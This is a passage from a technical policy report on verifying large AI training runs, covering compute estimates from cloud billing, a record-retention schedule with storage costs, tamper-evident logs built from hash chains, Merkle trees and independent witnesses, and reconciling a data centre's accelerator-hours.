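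If the developer declared 1.5 trillion tokens, its compute estimate would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold and about 3.5 times lower than the estimate from the bill. The Joint Research Centre compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a verifier would have good reason to ask about this larger gap.

The bill can differ from a model's reported total for innocent reasons. It includes failed experiments, which the Joint Research Centre recommends leaving out of the total. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* also reports that the Commission counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, whereas the Joint Research Centre's framework would mostly exclude data that other models could reuse. If the developer declares the hours for experiments, data generation and the final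 run, the schedule should therefore record them separately.

Billing data can't show what the chips were used for or how much of the time they were running. The same 21.6 million accelerator-hours could have been used to train four separate models with 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations each, all below the threshold, or to answer requests from the public for three months. Some of those hours may also have been idle, because providers bill reserved capacity by the day or month whether or not the customer uses it.

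A customer could also split one run between several providers. If it trained for 25 days at each of three providers, each would see about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. In this example the rate is 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, from which each provider could see that the customer could cross the threshold within a month, even if it left after 25 days.

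### Records of a training run

To tell one large run from four smaller ones, a verifier needs records that usually only the developer has. Shavit calls the full set a training transcript, which contains the settings needed to repeat the run, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints saved during the run. Under his proposal, the developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript and later open its contents inside an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier would never see the raw data.

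For the schedule, this comes down to four kinds of entry:

- hashes of the code and the configuration, including the random seed
- a hash of the list of data batches, in the order in which the model saw them
- a hash of every checkpoint, with its time and step number
- the time of every start, stop and restart, the number of accelerators, and the checkpoint from which each restart continued.

The random seed helps a verifier catch a trick that Shavit describes, in which a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" where the previous one ended. If the rules require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, the verifier can recompute those weights and notice that a supposedly new run began with a trained model.

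*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, includes a ledger that could serve as a template. Each entry records the step number, the identifiers of the documents in that batch, the model's test scores and a commitment to the updated weights. According to the paper, checking the ledger does not prove that the developer carried out the training correctly. *AIBoMGen* also records hashes during training, so that a verifier can check whether a file matches the one in the signed inventory.

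Ideally the developer would commit to the data and settings before the run begins. Shavit points out that this is difficult when a model learns by trial and error, because much of the data doesn't exist yet. In that case the developer could commit to each hour's data as it appears.

A restart log helps to reconcile the bill with the developer's own figures. If the example run crashed 200 times and lost half an hour of progress each time, a million accelerator-hours, or almost 5% of the bill, would have contributed nothing to the final model. Without the log, a verifier could mistake those hours for a hidden second run.

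To check a training run by repeating a segment of it, a verifier needs the full training state from the start of the segment and the actual weights from its end, not just hashes of them. Small variations in the hardware make two repetitions of the same training steps diverge, so the verifier can only check whether the new weights are close to the old ones, and a hash can only show whether they match exactly.

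*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) also uses a series of checkpoints as evidence, and notes that developers routinely save them during large runs. The main extra expense is keeping them.

### Records of a deployment

A deployment record should show which model ran, where, when, for whom and with which safeguards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes receipts that could show, for example, that a deployed model had passed a required evaluation or that filters against military use were in place. These receipts would need hardware features still under development, but a developer can already record the same facts in an ordinary log. The provider can use its own records to add which hardware ran the model and when.

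The log needs a hash of the deployed weights, the operator's legal name, the hardware's type and location, the start and end dates, and the version of each safeguard. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government register with some of the same information, including the developer, the computing used, the hardware and the security standards. To limit the burden, developers would mostly report what they already know and review their entries twice a year. Twice-yearly reviews are frequent enough for a register, but a log used in investigations should record changes as they happen, because a company might switch off a filter for only one weekend.

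Developers often compress a model before deploying it, so the deployed weights have a different hash from the final checkpoint. The log should contain both hashes and describe the conversion, because otherwise nobody can connect the deployed model to its training run.

All of this takes up very little space, unlike the requests themselves. A trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, is 4 TB of text a day, or 1.46 PB a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). If the average request and answer together contain 1,000 tokens, that is a billion requests a day. A 200-byte entry for each, with the time, account and model version, would add 200 GB a day, and a 32-byte hash of the text would add another 32 GB.

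The hash of a conversation is useful when someone else has kept a copy of the text. If a fraud victim has saved a chatbot's answer, a matching hash can show that the developer's system produced that text on a particular day. Anyone who mixes a random number into the hash for privacy also has to keep that number.

### What storage costs

Each parameter of the trillion-parameter model takes two bytes in 16-bit form, so one copy of the weights is 2 TB. To resume training exactly, the developer also needs a more precise copy of each weight (four bytes) and two running averages that guide its next update (eight bytes in total). A full checkpoint is therefore 14 TB. Saving one every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 checkpoints.

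Suppose instruments take 100 different readings from each accelerator every ten seconds, and each reading takes up 16 bytes. Over 90 days, this telemetry comes to about 12 TB.

CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, lists Amazon's standard storage at $0.023 per gigabyte per month and its cheapest archive, Glacier Deep Archive, at $0.00099.

| Record | Size | Standard storage, per month | Archive, per month | Archive, five years |
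|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,160 hashes of 32 bytes | 69 kB | Under 1 cent | Under 1 cent | Under 1 cent |
| Telemetry | 12.4 TB | $286 | $12 | $740 |
| Hourly weights | 4.3 PB | $99,000 | $4,300 | $257,000 |
| Hourly full training state | 30 PB | $696,000 | $30,000 | $1.8 million |

These figures are for one copy, with prices unchanged for five years, and exclude upload and transfer fees. A large provider has its own disks and would pay less than the list price.

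The rental bill is much larger. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per accelerator-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At $2.35, the 90-day run costs about $51 million. A shorter contract would probably cost more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, published by a company that rents out accelerators, cites a median of about $3.39 for on-demand rental, or $73 million for the run. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of capacity at $5.97, or $129 million.

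Even at the lowest of these three rents, keeping hourly weights in the archive for five years would cost about 0.5% of the rent, and keeping the full training state would cost about 3.5%. In standard storage, the full state would cost $42 million over five years, or more than 80% of the rent. The type of storage therefore affects the cost more than how often the developer saves a checkpoint.

Request text is also cheap to store. At a trillion tokens a day, thirty days of text would cost about $2,800 a month in standard storage, and a full year's text would cost about $1,400 a month in the archive. The reason to delete it quickly is privacy. The schedule needs an explicit limit because storage costs would do little to deter a company that wants to keep everything.

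AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges for at least 180 days of storage in its low-priced Deep Archive tier, according to its price page, *Amazon S3*. This minimum rarely changes the decision, because 180 days in Deep Archive cost about as much as eight days in standard storage.

The charge for small files is more likely to surprise a developer. AWS adds 40 kB of billable data to every archived object. A developer that archived a billion request hashes a day as separate files would pay for an extra 40 TB a day, ten times the size of the text. It would also pay $5,000 a day in upload fees at the price in AWS's examples, $0.005 per thousand uploads. Combining the hashes into one file an hour avoids nearly all of both charges.

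### Getting the records back

Archives are cheap partly because the provider expects customers to retrieve little. LeanOps, a cloud consultancy, says restoring 10 TB from Deep Archive costs $200 and takes at least 12 hours. That delay hardly affects an investigation of a training run from last year, but it could hinder a search for an intruder who is still in the system, so recent telemetry should stay in standard storage.

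AWS also charges the standard storage rate for the restored copy, on top of the archive rate for the original, and then charges for moving data out. AWS's examples use $0.02 per gigabyte for a transfer between two of its regions and $0.09 for a transfer to the internet. CloudBerry Lab's *Amazon Glacier Retrieval Pricing Explained* lists rates that fall to $0.05 for volumes above 150 TB a month.

Retrieving the full 30 PB and sending it to an outside verifier would cost roughly $600,000 for restoration, $700,000 for a month of temporary storage and $1.5 million for the transfer. The total of $2.8 million is $1 million more than the cost of keeping the data in the archive for five years. Slower bulk restoration would save about $500,000. A customer of this size could also negotiate prices. AWS asks customers that move more than 500 TB a month to contact it about pricing, and its EU customers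 can request reduced transfer rates for eligible uses under the European Data Act.

A verifier would rarely need all 30 PB. To repeat one hour of training, for example, it would need the full state at the beginning (14 TB), the weights at the end (2 TB) and that hour's training data (about 10 GB for text). Retrieving these 16 TB, keeping them available for a month and sending them to the verifier would cost about $2,100.

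This suggests keeping a small number of such pairs and deleting the other checkpoints. Twelve pairs take 192 TB and cost about $11,400 to archive for five years. The developer must not choose the pairs, since it could pick twelve hours in which it behaved honestly. Instead, it could give the hashes to an outsider every day, and a random draw would then determine whether to keep a pair from the past 24 hours. The developer would have to hold only one day's checkpoints at a time, which would cost about $23,000 over the run.

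Twelve random checks is a compromise. If a fifth of the recorded hours were false, twelve checks would have a 93% chance of including at least one false hour. If only a twentieth were false, the chance would be 46%. Both figures assume that repeating a false hour always exposes it, which nobody can yet guarantee. Shavit notes that researchers have already found ways to fake checkpoints that pass an earlier version of this test.

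### Staff, checks and small providers

Storage is one of three running costs that Shavit identifies. Another is the time chips lose while they pause to save their state. Pausing for one minute every hour would cost 1.7% of the example run, or about $850,000, whereas pausing for five seconds every hour would cost about $70,000. Developers already save checkpoints, so much of this expense is not new, but a rule requiring more frequent checkpoints would add to it.

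The third cost is the computing needed to check the records. Repeating one hour of the run takes 10,000 accelerator-hours, or $23,500 at the contract price. Repeating all twelve hours would cost $282,000, about 25 times as much as storing the pairs for five years.

Staff costs are harder to estimate, but an illustrative assumption shows how the burden depends on a provider's size. Suppose two engineers maintain the archive, answer requests and test the backups, and each costs $250,000 a year including overheads. A provider that rents out 10,000 accelerators all year at $2.35 an hour each has revenue of about $206 million, so the two engineers would cost 0.24% of revenue. For a provider with 500 accelerators, they would cost almost 5%.

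Small providers therefore need lighter duties, and their limited computing capacity also supports this. At 40% utilisation, a provider with 500 accelerators would need its whole fleet for about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ operations. It could reasonably keep only bills, customer identities and any hashes its customers supply. Exempting it completely would be risky, because a developer could split a run between many small providers. Heim and colleagues consider a standard format across providers crucial for preventing this, because it would let a regulator add up one customer's use.

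The Joint Research Centre's approach would also reduce developers' paperwork by letting them leave minor training techniques out of their detailed accounts, unless a regulator asks, if these together use less than 20% of the total computing. The Centre warns that verification requirements invariably make monitoring more complex and could add substantial costs.

### Who should pay

Shavit argues that developers would accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, even if governments could force them to pay either. In the example, the total is about $473,000, or 0.9% of the rent. That includes about $39,000 to store the selected checkpoints and the telemetry, including the daily holding of checkpoints, and about $29,000 for a second copy with another company, almost half of it for the transfer. The twelve checks cost $282,000, and three months of the two engineers' time costs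 about $123,000.

The customer should pay for storage because it causes the expense, and $68,000 for both copies is only about a third of a cent per accelerator-hour. The customer should pay in advance, because if it goes bankrupt it will not pay for the fourth year of storage, and storage companies eventually delete data when nobody pays. A developer with its own data centre could pay the outside archive directly.

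The verifier, however, should pay for routine retrieval and repeated computation. If it paid nothing, it would have little reason to limit its requests, and a rival government could use them to tie up a developer's staff. The money could come from a levy on large training runs, which would spare taxpayers the expense of supervising companies that can spend $51 million on one run. If the verifier finds a false record, it should recover the cost of the check from the developer.

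### A recommended schedule

The periods below are recommendations and do not replace any longer period that a law requires. The costs are for one copy, at the list prices above.

| Record | Form | Who keeps it | For how long | Storage cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of code, settings, data order, all checkpoints and deployed weights | Hashes | Developer, provider and an outsider | Indefinitely | Under $1 a decade |
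| Accelerator-hours, chip model, machine map, data entering and leaving | Readable | Provider | 10 years | A few dollars |
| Customer's legal identity and owner | Readable, encrypted | Provider | 10 years | A few dollars |
| Starts, stops and restarts; deployment dates, operator and safeguards | Readable | Developer; provider for the hardware | 10 years | A few dollars |
| Telemetry | Readable, full detail | Provider | 5 years, the first in standard storage | $4,000 |
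| Twelve random pairs of checkpoints, with the data for those hours | Encrypted copies | Developer, with a copy elsewhere | 5 years | $11,400 |
| All other checkpoints | Full copies | Developer | Until the daily draw, or as long as the developer needs them | $23,000 |
| Request entries without text | Readable, with a hash of the text | Developer | 1 year | $1,950 a month |
| Request text | Readable, encrypted | Developer | 30 days at most, or not at all | $2,800 a month |

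Keeping the basic facts for ten years matches the EU's longest retention period for model documentation. Keeping telemetry for five years is a judgement, but cutting that to one year would save only about $600.

The provider's records also have to cover its whole fleet, including idle machines and customers who don't train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry of all workloads in a data centre for this purpose.

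A provider or developer that can afford only part of the schedule should begin with the hashes and the billing records. It can buy more storage next year, but it can't give an outsider a hash of the original data once it has deleted that data or might have changed it.

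## Making later changes detectable

The hashes in the record schedule cost almost nothing to keep, but they protect the other records only if nobody can replace them undetected. Changes by an intruder who breaks in after an entry is made are fairly easy to detect, but changes by the provider's own management are harder, because management controls the machines, the keys and the software that computes the hashes. Management can rewrite a simple chain of hashes in seconds, but to alter a log countersigned by outside organisations without detection, it would have to corrupt several of those organisations.

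### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry in a log to the one before. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the new record, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous link, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Suppose a billing log has 1,000 entries, and customer 4471's June line is entry 500. If an employee changes 2,048 accelerators to 204 in that line, link 500 no longer matches its record. If the employee corrects link 500 as well, link 501 is wrong.

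But the employee can recompute all of the remaining hashes, about 500 of them, in well under a second on a laptop, and the resulting chain will be internally consistent. The owner of the log can also delete the last 50 entries, and the remaining 950 will still form a consistent chain.

Each link in a hash chain depends on every record before it. An auditor who wrote down link 1,000 in July would therefore notice a later change to any of those records. The chain is useful because the auditor needs to keep only one hash, however long the log is.

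### Keys that the logging machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a logging machine that an intruder may one day take over and that only occasionally contacts a trusted machine elsewhere. Their method works as follows:

1. The logging machine picks a random starting key, A₀, and sends it securely to the trusted machine.
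2. For each entry, it extends a hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the new link. Nobody without that key can compute the code.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one and irretrievably erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over the logging machine after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. The intruder can hash that key repeatedly to get every later key, so later entries can't be trusted as evidence. Computing earlier keys would require reversing the hash, which is infeasible, so the intruder can't produce a valid code for an altered entry 500. The trusted machine still has A₀ and can regenerate every key to check every code. The intruder can delete earlier entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap the next time the two machines connect.

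The method also makes it possible to detect that someone has cut a log short. The logging machine writes an opening entry and, when it finishes, a closing entry, and then erases the last key. If a finished log has no closing entry, its end is missing.

For a compute provider, this is a good defence against a hacker, a dismissed employee or an AI agent that breaks into the logging server and wants to change entries made before the break-in. It doesn't stop management, which can have a technician copy A₀ before the machine erases it. The trusted machine's owner could also forge entries, because that machine holds the same key. Signatures avoid this second problem because checking one doesn't require the secret key. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that uses signatures and calls that version far more practical.

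### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* addresses a harder case, in which a document's owner wants to change its date and the time-stamping service colludes. The paper proposes linking the hashes of many clients' documents. Each client sends the service only a hash, so the service never sees the document, and the client's certificate refers to other clients' hashes. To back-date a document, the owner and the service would have to insert its hash among hashes whose certificates other clients already hold.

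The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the current hash in the New York Times. Rewriting an older part of that chain would require altering every surviving copy of the newspaper, though someone does have to keep a copy. Haber and Stornetta say in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the method's security depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available.

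A hash printed in a newspaper proves that a record existed before the newspaper appeared. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) also explain how to prove that a record is no older than a given moment, by including in it something that nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. A provider could put such a value into each hour's telemetry file to show that it hadn't prepared the file weeks earlier. The readings inside could still be old, however, unless the instrument itself signs the value together with each reading.

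### Merkle trees

With a plain chain, an auditor who wants to check one old entry must work through every link between that entry and the published hash. A Merkle tree removes most of this work. The provider hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash is left, called the root. In this tree of eight entries, h3 is the hash of record 3, and [1-4] is the hash that covers records 1 to 4:

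```
                      root
                  /           \
          [1-4]                   [5-8]
         /     \                 /     \
    [1-2]       [3-4]       [5-6]       [7-8]
    /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
  h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7    h8
```

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether record 3 is in the log. The provider hands over the record and an inclusion proof of three hashes: h4, [1-2] and [5-8]. The auditor then does four calculations:

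1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4, and hash them to get [3-4].
3. Join [1-2] and [3-4], and hash them to get [1-4].
4. Join [1-4] and [5-8], and hash them to get the root.

If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, the auditor knows that record 3 is in the log, unaltered and in third place, without having seen any of the other seven records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a billion entries needs a proof of about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 960 bytes. Complete proofs in a working system can be somewhat larger. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could prove that any given event was present with about 3,100 bytes, whereas a hash chain needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB.

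A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor stored a root on 1 July, when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of [1-4] joined with [5-6]. On 2 July the log has eight entries and a new root. The provider sends three hashes, [1-4], [5-6] and [7-8], and the auditor uses them twice:

- Joining and hashing [1-4] and [5-6] must give the root of 1 July.
- Joining and hashing [5-6] and [7-8] gives [5-8], and joining and hashing [1-4] and [5-8] must give the root of 2 July.

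If the provider altered record 3 overnight, the hash [1-4] has changed. Neither its old value nor its new value produces both the old root and the new one, so no set of hashes will pass both checks. A consistency proof for a billion entries takes at most 31 hashes.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. A developer that answers a billion requests a day produces about 11,600 entries a second, but it can sign one root per batch instead of signing after every entry.

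The tree also supports searches. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each branch carries a summary of the entries below it, which is included in the branch's hash. For a compute provider, the summary could be the largest number of accelerators used by any job in the branch. When a verifier asks for every job above 1,000 accelerators, the provider returns those jobs and, for each branch it leaves out, the branch's hash and a summary of 1,000 or less. The verifier can then confirm that the provider hasn't omitted any logged job above that size. The provider has to choose the summary when it creates the log, because it can't add another later.

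### Certificate Transparency

The best-known Merkle-tree logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates with which websites prove their identity to browsers. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a certificate issued to the wrong party lets that party impersonate the website. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, published the first specification, *Certificate Transparency*, in 2013. The second, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the proofs above in detail. It also adds a 0 byte to the front of each record and a 1 byte to the front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The IETF classes this second version as experimental.

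When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp promising to add the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers can refuse certificates without one. If the operator can't produce an inclusion proof after that time, the timestamp is signed evidence that it broke its promise. A compute provider could give its customers the same kind of receipt with each invoice. If the provider then dropped an invoice from the log it shows regulators, the customer could use the receipt to prove the omission.

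The log doesn't block or flag bad certificates, so website owners have to watch it for certificates they never requested. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the same need for monitoring in software. An attacker who publishes a malicious version of a module written in the Go programming language can't hide the log entry, but the module's maintainers will learn of it quickly only if they monitor the log.

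### Split views and witnesses

A consistency proof compares two roots that one reader holds, so a dishonest provider could show different logs to different readers. This is called a split view. For example, the customer's log could show that customer 4471 used 2,048 accelerators in June, matching the invoice, while the regulator's log shows 204. Both readers would receive valid inclusion proofs, and valid consistency proofs for as long as the provider extends both logs. They can detect the split view by comparing their roots for the same number of entries. The two different signed roots then prove the fraud.

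An early draft of the second specification, by Laurie, said that Merkle trees remove the need to trust logs blindly, because comparing roots is an efficient way to expose a split view. The published version says that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party, because the specification gives them no way to compare roots. The change is sensible because, although comparing two roots is trivial, a regulator and a customer who have never met won't do it unless somebody sets up a channel between them.

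One such channel is a witness, an independent organisation that stores the latest root and the number of entries. When the provider presents a new root, the witness requires a consistency proof from the old one, checks it and countersigns. An honest witness can't countersign both versions of the log in a split view, because the second would fail the check. Readers accept only roots with enough countersignatures. Each update is about a kilobyte and contains no customer data.

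If there are n witnesses and readers require q countersignatures on each root, two conflicting roots need 2q countersignatures in total, so at least 2q − n witnesses must have signed both.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Five of seven witnesses is a reasonable choice for a large provider. The witnesses might include a regulator, a university, an insurer and a customers' association, preferably in more than one country. Neither a subsidiary of the provider nor a company that gets most of its revenue from the provider should count.

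Browser security uses a related precaution. Transparency policies often require two or more signed timestamps for each certificate, according to an IETF draft on a newer kind of certificate. If the timestamps come from different logs, a dishonest certificate authority needs the cooperation of more than one log operator.

### How often to publish, and when to start a new log

The provider can still rewrite anything it logged after the last published root. If it publishes a root at midnight, a manager can edit the whole day's job records that evening, and no proof will show the edits.

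Schneier and Kelsey suggest choosing how often the logging machine sends its entries away according to how often one expects a break-in. If one expects a break-in every minute, the machine should send entries at least once or twice a minute. This reasoning doesn't apply to dishonest management, which is always in control. The relevant interval there is the time between an event and someone at the company realising that its record is embarrassing. It could be a quarter of an hour for a serious accident, or a year for a training run that broke a promise to a regulator.

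A one-minute interval between roots covers nearly all such cases and takes little storage. A root with its countersignatures might take 500 bytes, or about 260 MB a year. The provider should also print or post one root a day somewhere public, in case the witnesses disappear. A witness should raise an alarm when a root is more than a few minutes late.

The delay in adding an entry to a log and the delay in showing readers an up-to-date root can add up. In Certificate Transparency, the operator may take up to a set maximum time to add an entry, and may also show readers a root that is out of date by the same amount. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can therefore be in use for twice the maximum before anyone can find it. A provider that promises to log jobs within an hour and publishes a new root every hour should likewise describe its delay as two hours.

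The provider can log readings in batches. The 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example produce 6 million readings a minute, or 96 MB. The provider can put each minute's readings in one file and log the file's hash, which makes 1,440 telemetry entries a day. An auditor who wants to check one reading will then need the whole file for that minute, unless the provider builds a hash tree inside each file.

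Records kept for ten years or more may also outlast the security of their hash function. Laurie and colleagues don't allow a log to change its function midway. The operator has to freeze the old log and should start another. A provider changing hash functions should hash the original records again with the new function and publish the result before anyone can forge a record that matches an old hash. Hashing only the old tree's root with the new function isn't enough, because a forger could still find a different record that fits the old tree. Checkpoints that the developer has deleted can't be hashed again, so their old hashes gradually lose their value as evidence.

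### An audit log for the archive

The archive needs an audit log of its own, because people will read, copy and delete the records in it. The entries should cover at least these events:

| Event | What to write down | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Person or program, record, time, reason | Snooping on customers, or someone finding out what evidence exists |
| Export | The same, plus the destination and a hash of the exported file | Leaks, and later differences between the export and the original |
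| Deletion | Hash of the record, the rule that allowed deletion, who approved it | Deletion before the due date or during a legal hold (an order to keep possible evidence) |
| Change to a retention setting | Old and new values, who asked, who approved | A plan to let evidence expire early |
| Clock change | Time before and after, source of the correction | Back-dating |
| Use of a key | Which key, on which machine, what it signed or decrypted | Signatures that nobody can explain |
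| Gap in collection | Source, last entry before the gap, first entry after it, cause if known | An instrument that someone switched off |

Changes to retention settings should trigger the fastest alarm. If an administrator shortens the retention period for telemetry from five years to thirty days, the storage software will automatically delete the older records overnight and log each deletion as routine.

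Gaps in the log need a different method, since a machine that has stopped can't record its own absence. Each source should number its entries and send one every minute, even when it has nothing to report. The receiving machine can then detect missing entries and record the gap itself. This would also help find faults like Microsoft's 2024 monitoring bug, in which software kept running but failed to upload its logs.

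The people who administer the archive shouldn't administer its audit log, and the witnesses should receive the root hashes of both. In a further safeguard from Schneier and Kelsey, two logging machines exchange their latest hashes and each records the other's in its own log. A provider and its largest customer could do this once an hour. To rewrite last month's entries undetected, the provider would then need the customer, and any other company that had exchanged hashes with the customer, to rewrite their logs too.

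Somebody also has to read the entries. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its owner knows nobody will audit it. Software can compare every deletion with the retention schedule and every use of a key with an approved task, and report any mismatch to someone outside the operations team. Customers could also receive a notice whenever a person opens their records.

### Tools available now

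Rekor is the logging tool closest to ready for use. It comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announces the general availability of the second version, whose public log accepts entries from 6 October 2025. This version stores the log as "tiles", which NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes as static files that never change. Tiles are cheaper to serve than a live database. NVIDIA's AICR project signs its records to Rekor v2 by default.

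Rekor's main weakness is the split view, in which a log shows different versions of itself to different readers. Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, which announced a test version, listed built-in witnessing among the major changes, but at general availability the project still promised it "soon". A provider should confirm that witnessing works before relying on Rekor to detect tampering by its own management.

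Rekor's public instance wouldn't suit confidential compute records, but a provider can run a private one. When Rekor's second version became generally available, Sigstore advised private operators on Google's cloud to move to it and was still working on support for other clouds. Sigstore's documentation gives an availability target of 99.5% for the public instance, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year, so anyone who submits roots to it needs to queue them during outages. Users must also store the signed records and inclusion proofs themselves. Sigstore periodically replaces its public log and freezes the old one shortly afterwards, so a provider that keeps records for ten years would go through many such changes.

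Certificate Transparency has moved towards the same design with "static" logs, which serve tiles through a standard interface. The mailing-list thread *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025) points to checking code that clients can use with both the 2013 interface and the static one. A provider could reuse the code and the file layout, but not the logs, which accept only website certificates.

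The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file of a trained model and signs the list of hashes, optionally through Sigstore. It is suitable for showing that deployed weights are the finished files the developer signed. It doesn't record a training run or who used which accelerators.

In June 2026, the IETF published a general design, called SCITT, for exchanging records between companies. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a "transparency service". The service checks the statement against its admission policy, logs it and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. The issuer can encrypt the statement and can also register it with a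 second service. For example, a provider could register each month's accelerator-hours with services run by two regulators.

SCITT is on the IETF's standards track, so it has more formal standing than the second version of Certificate Transparency. But it is an architecture, so a provider would still need software that implements it. Birkholz and colleagues designed it for software supply chains, though they say it also suits other supply chains, including hardware. They do not specify how parties store statements or learn of new ones, so a compute scheme would have to decide both and define a common format for accelerator-hours.

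### Whether a blockchain is necessary

Hash chains were in use before blockchains, although vendors sometimes claim that only a blockchain can make records permanent. A blockchain is a hash chain that many parties hold copies of, along with a procedure for agreeing on the next block. According to Decentralized Thoughts, Surety's hash chain was running more than a decade before Bitcoin existed, and the paper that introduced Bitcoin cites Haber and Stornetta.

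Bitcoin's agreement procedure lets strangers who might spend the same coin twice agree on which payment came first without trusting anyone to decide. A compute provider doesn't need this procedure because it is the only author of its own log. Outsiders do need to know that the provider has shown everyone the same history, but a handful of witnesses can establish that at much lower cost.

A private blockchain gives no more protection than a simple chain if the provider runs all the machines, because management can rebuild either from the beginning. Putting the records themselves on a public blockchain is worse, because it would expose customers and make it practically impossible to erase personal data.

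A public blockchain has one good use here, as a place where the provider can post its daily root for a small fee, much as Surety does in the newspaper. This might appeal to rival governments that can't agree on any witness. It would supplement the witnesses rather than replace them, because the blockchain accepts any hash and nobody checks whether today's root is consistent with yesterday's.

### What the mathematics leaves open

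A Merkle-tree log can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written or that an entry was never made, even with seven honest witnesses and a new root every minute. In the email that Travis H. quotes, Kelsey says of his own method that cryptographic audit logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

Early commitment makes such lies harder to maintain. A provider that understates customer 4471's hours must choose the false figure in June, before it knows what an investigator will ask, and can't quietly change it in December if the power readings or the customer's invoice contradict it.

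## Checking that the records are true and complete

To find entries that are missing or were false from the start, a verifier needs evidence that the provider didn't write, such as a count of the installed chips, a customer's copy of the bill, or the result of repeating part of the computation. The simplest check, which needs only ordinary billing data, compares the accelerator-hours in the log with the capacity of the hardware. Repeating parts of a training run works in experiments, but researchers keep finding ways to fool it. Devices that record a data centre's traffic, chips that certify their own work, and mathematical proofs of a computation are further from use on frontier models.

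### Adding up the accelerator-hours

Every installed accelerator supplies 24 accelerator-hours a day, whether or not anybody uses it. If a provider has to account for all of them, it can't hide a job by leaving it out of the log, because the missing hours will appear as a gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this "compute accounting". A developer could show that it had trained no model above some limit by documenting everything else its chips did.

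A data centre with 20,000 accelerators has 14.4 million accelerator-hours in June. Its accounts might look like this:

| Entry | Accelerator-hours | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 4471 | 1,474,560 | The customer's invoice |
| Other customers | 9,800,000 | Their invoices |
| The provider's own jobs | 1,200,000 | Job records, power readings |
| Machines under repair | 720,000 | Serial numbers, repair orders |
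| Idle machines | 405,440 | Low power readings |
| **Unexplained** | **800,000** | None |
| **Total capacity** | **14,400,000** | Count of installed chips |

The unexplained hours equal 1,111 accelerators working all month. At 40% utilisation, they could do about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in that month, so a secret training run would need almost nine months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. In a data centre ten times larger, the same percentage would equal 11,000 accelerators, which could reach the threshold in 26 days. The verifier should therefore limit the unexplained remainder to a fixed number of accelerator-hours across all the provider's sites, instead of a percentage.

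This check depends on an accurate count of the chips. Purchase records and serial numbers help, but the alleged fraud involving a warehouse of replica servers suggests an inspector should also see the machines run. Electricity meters can then show whether chips the provider lists as idle or broken are in use.

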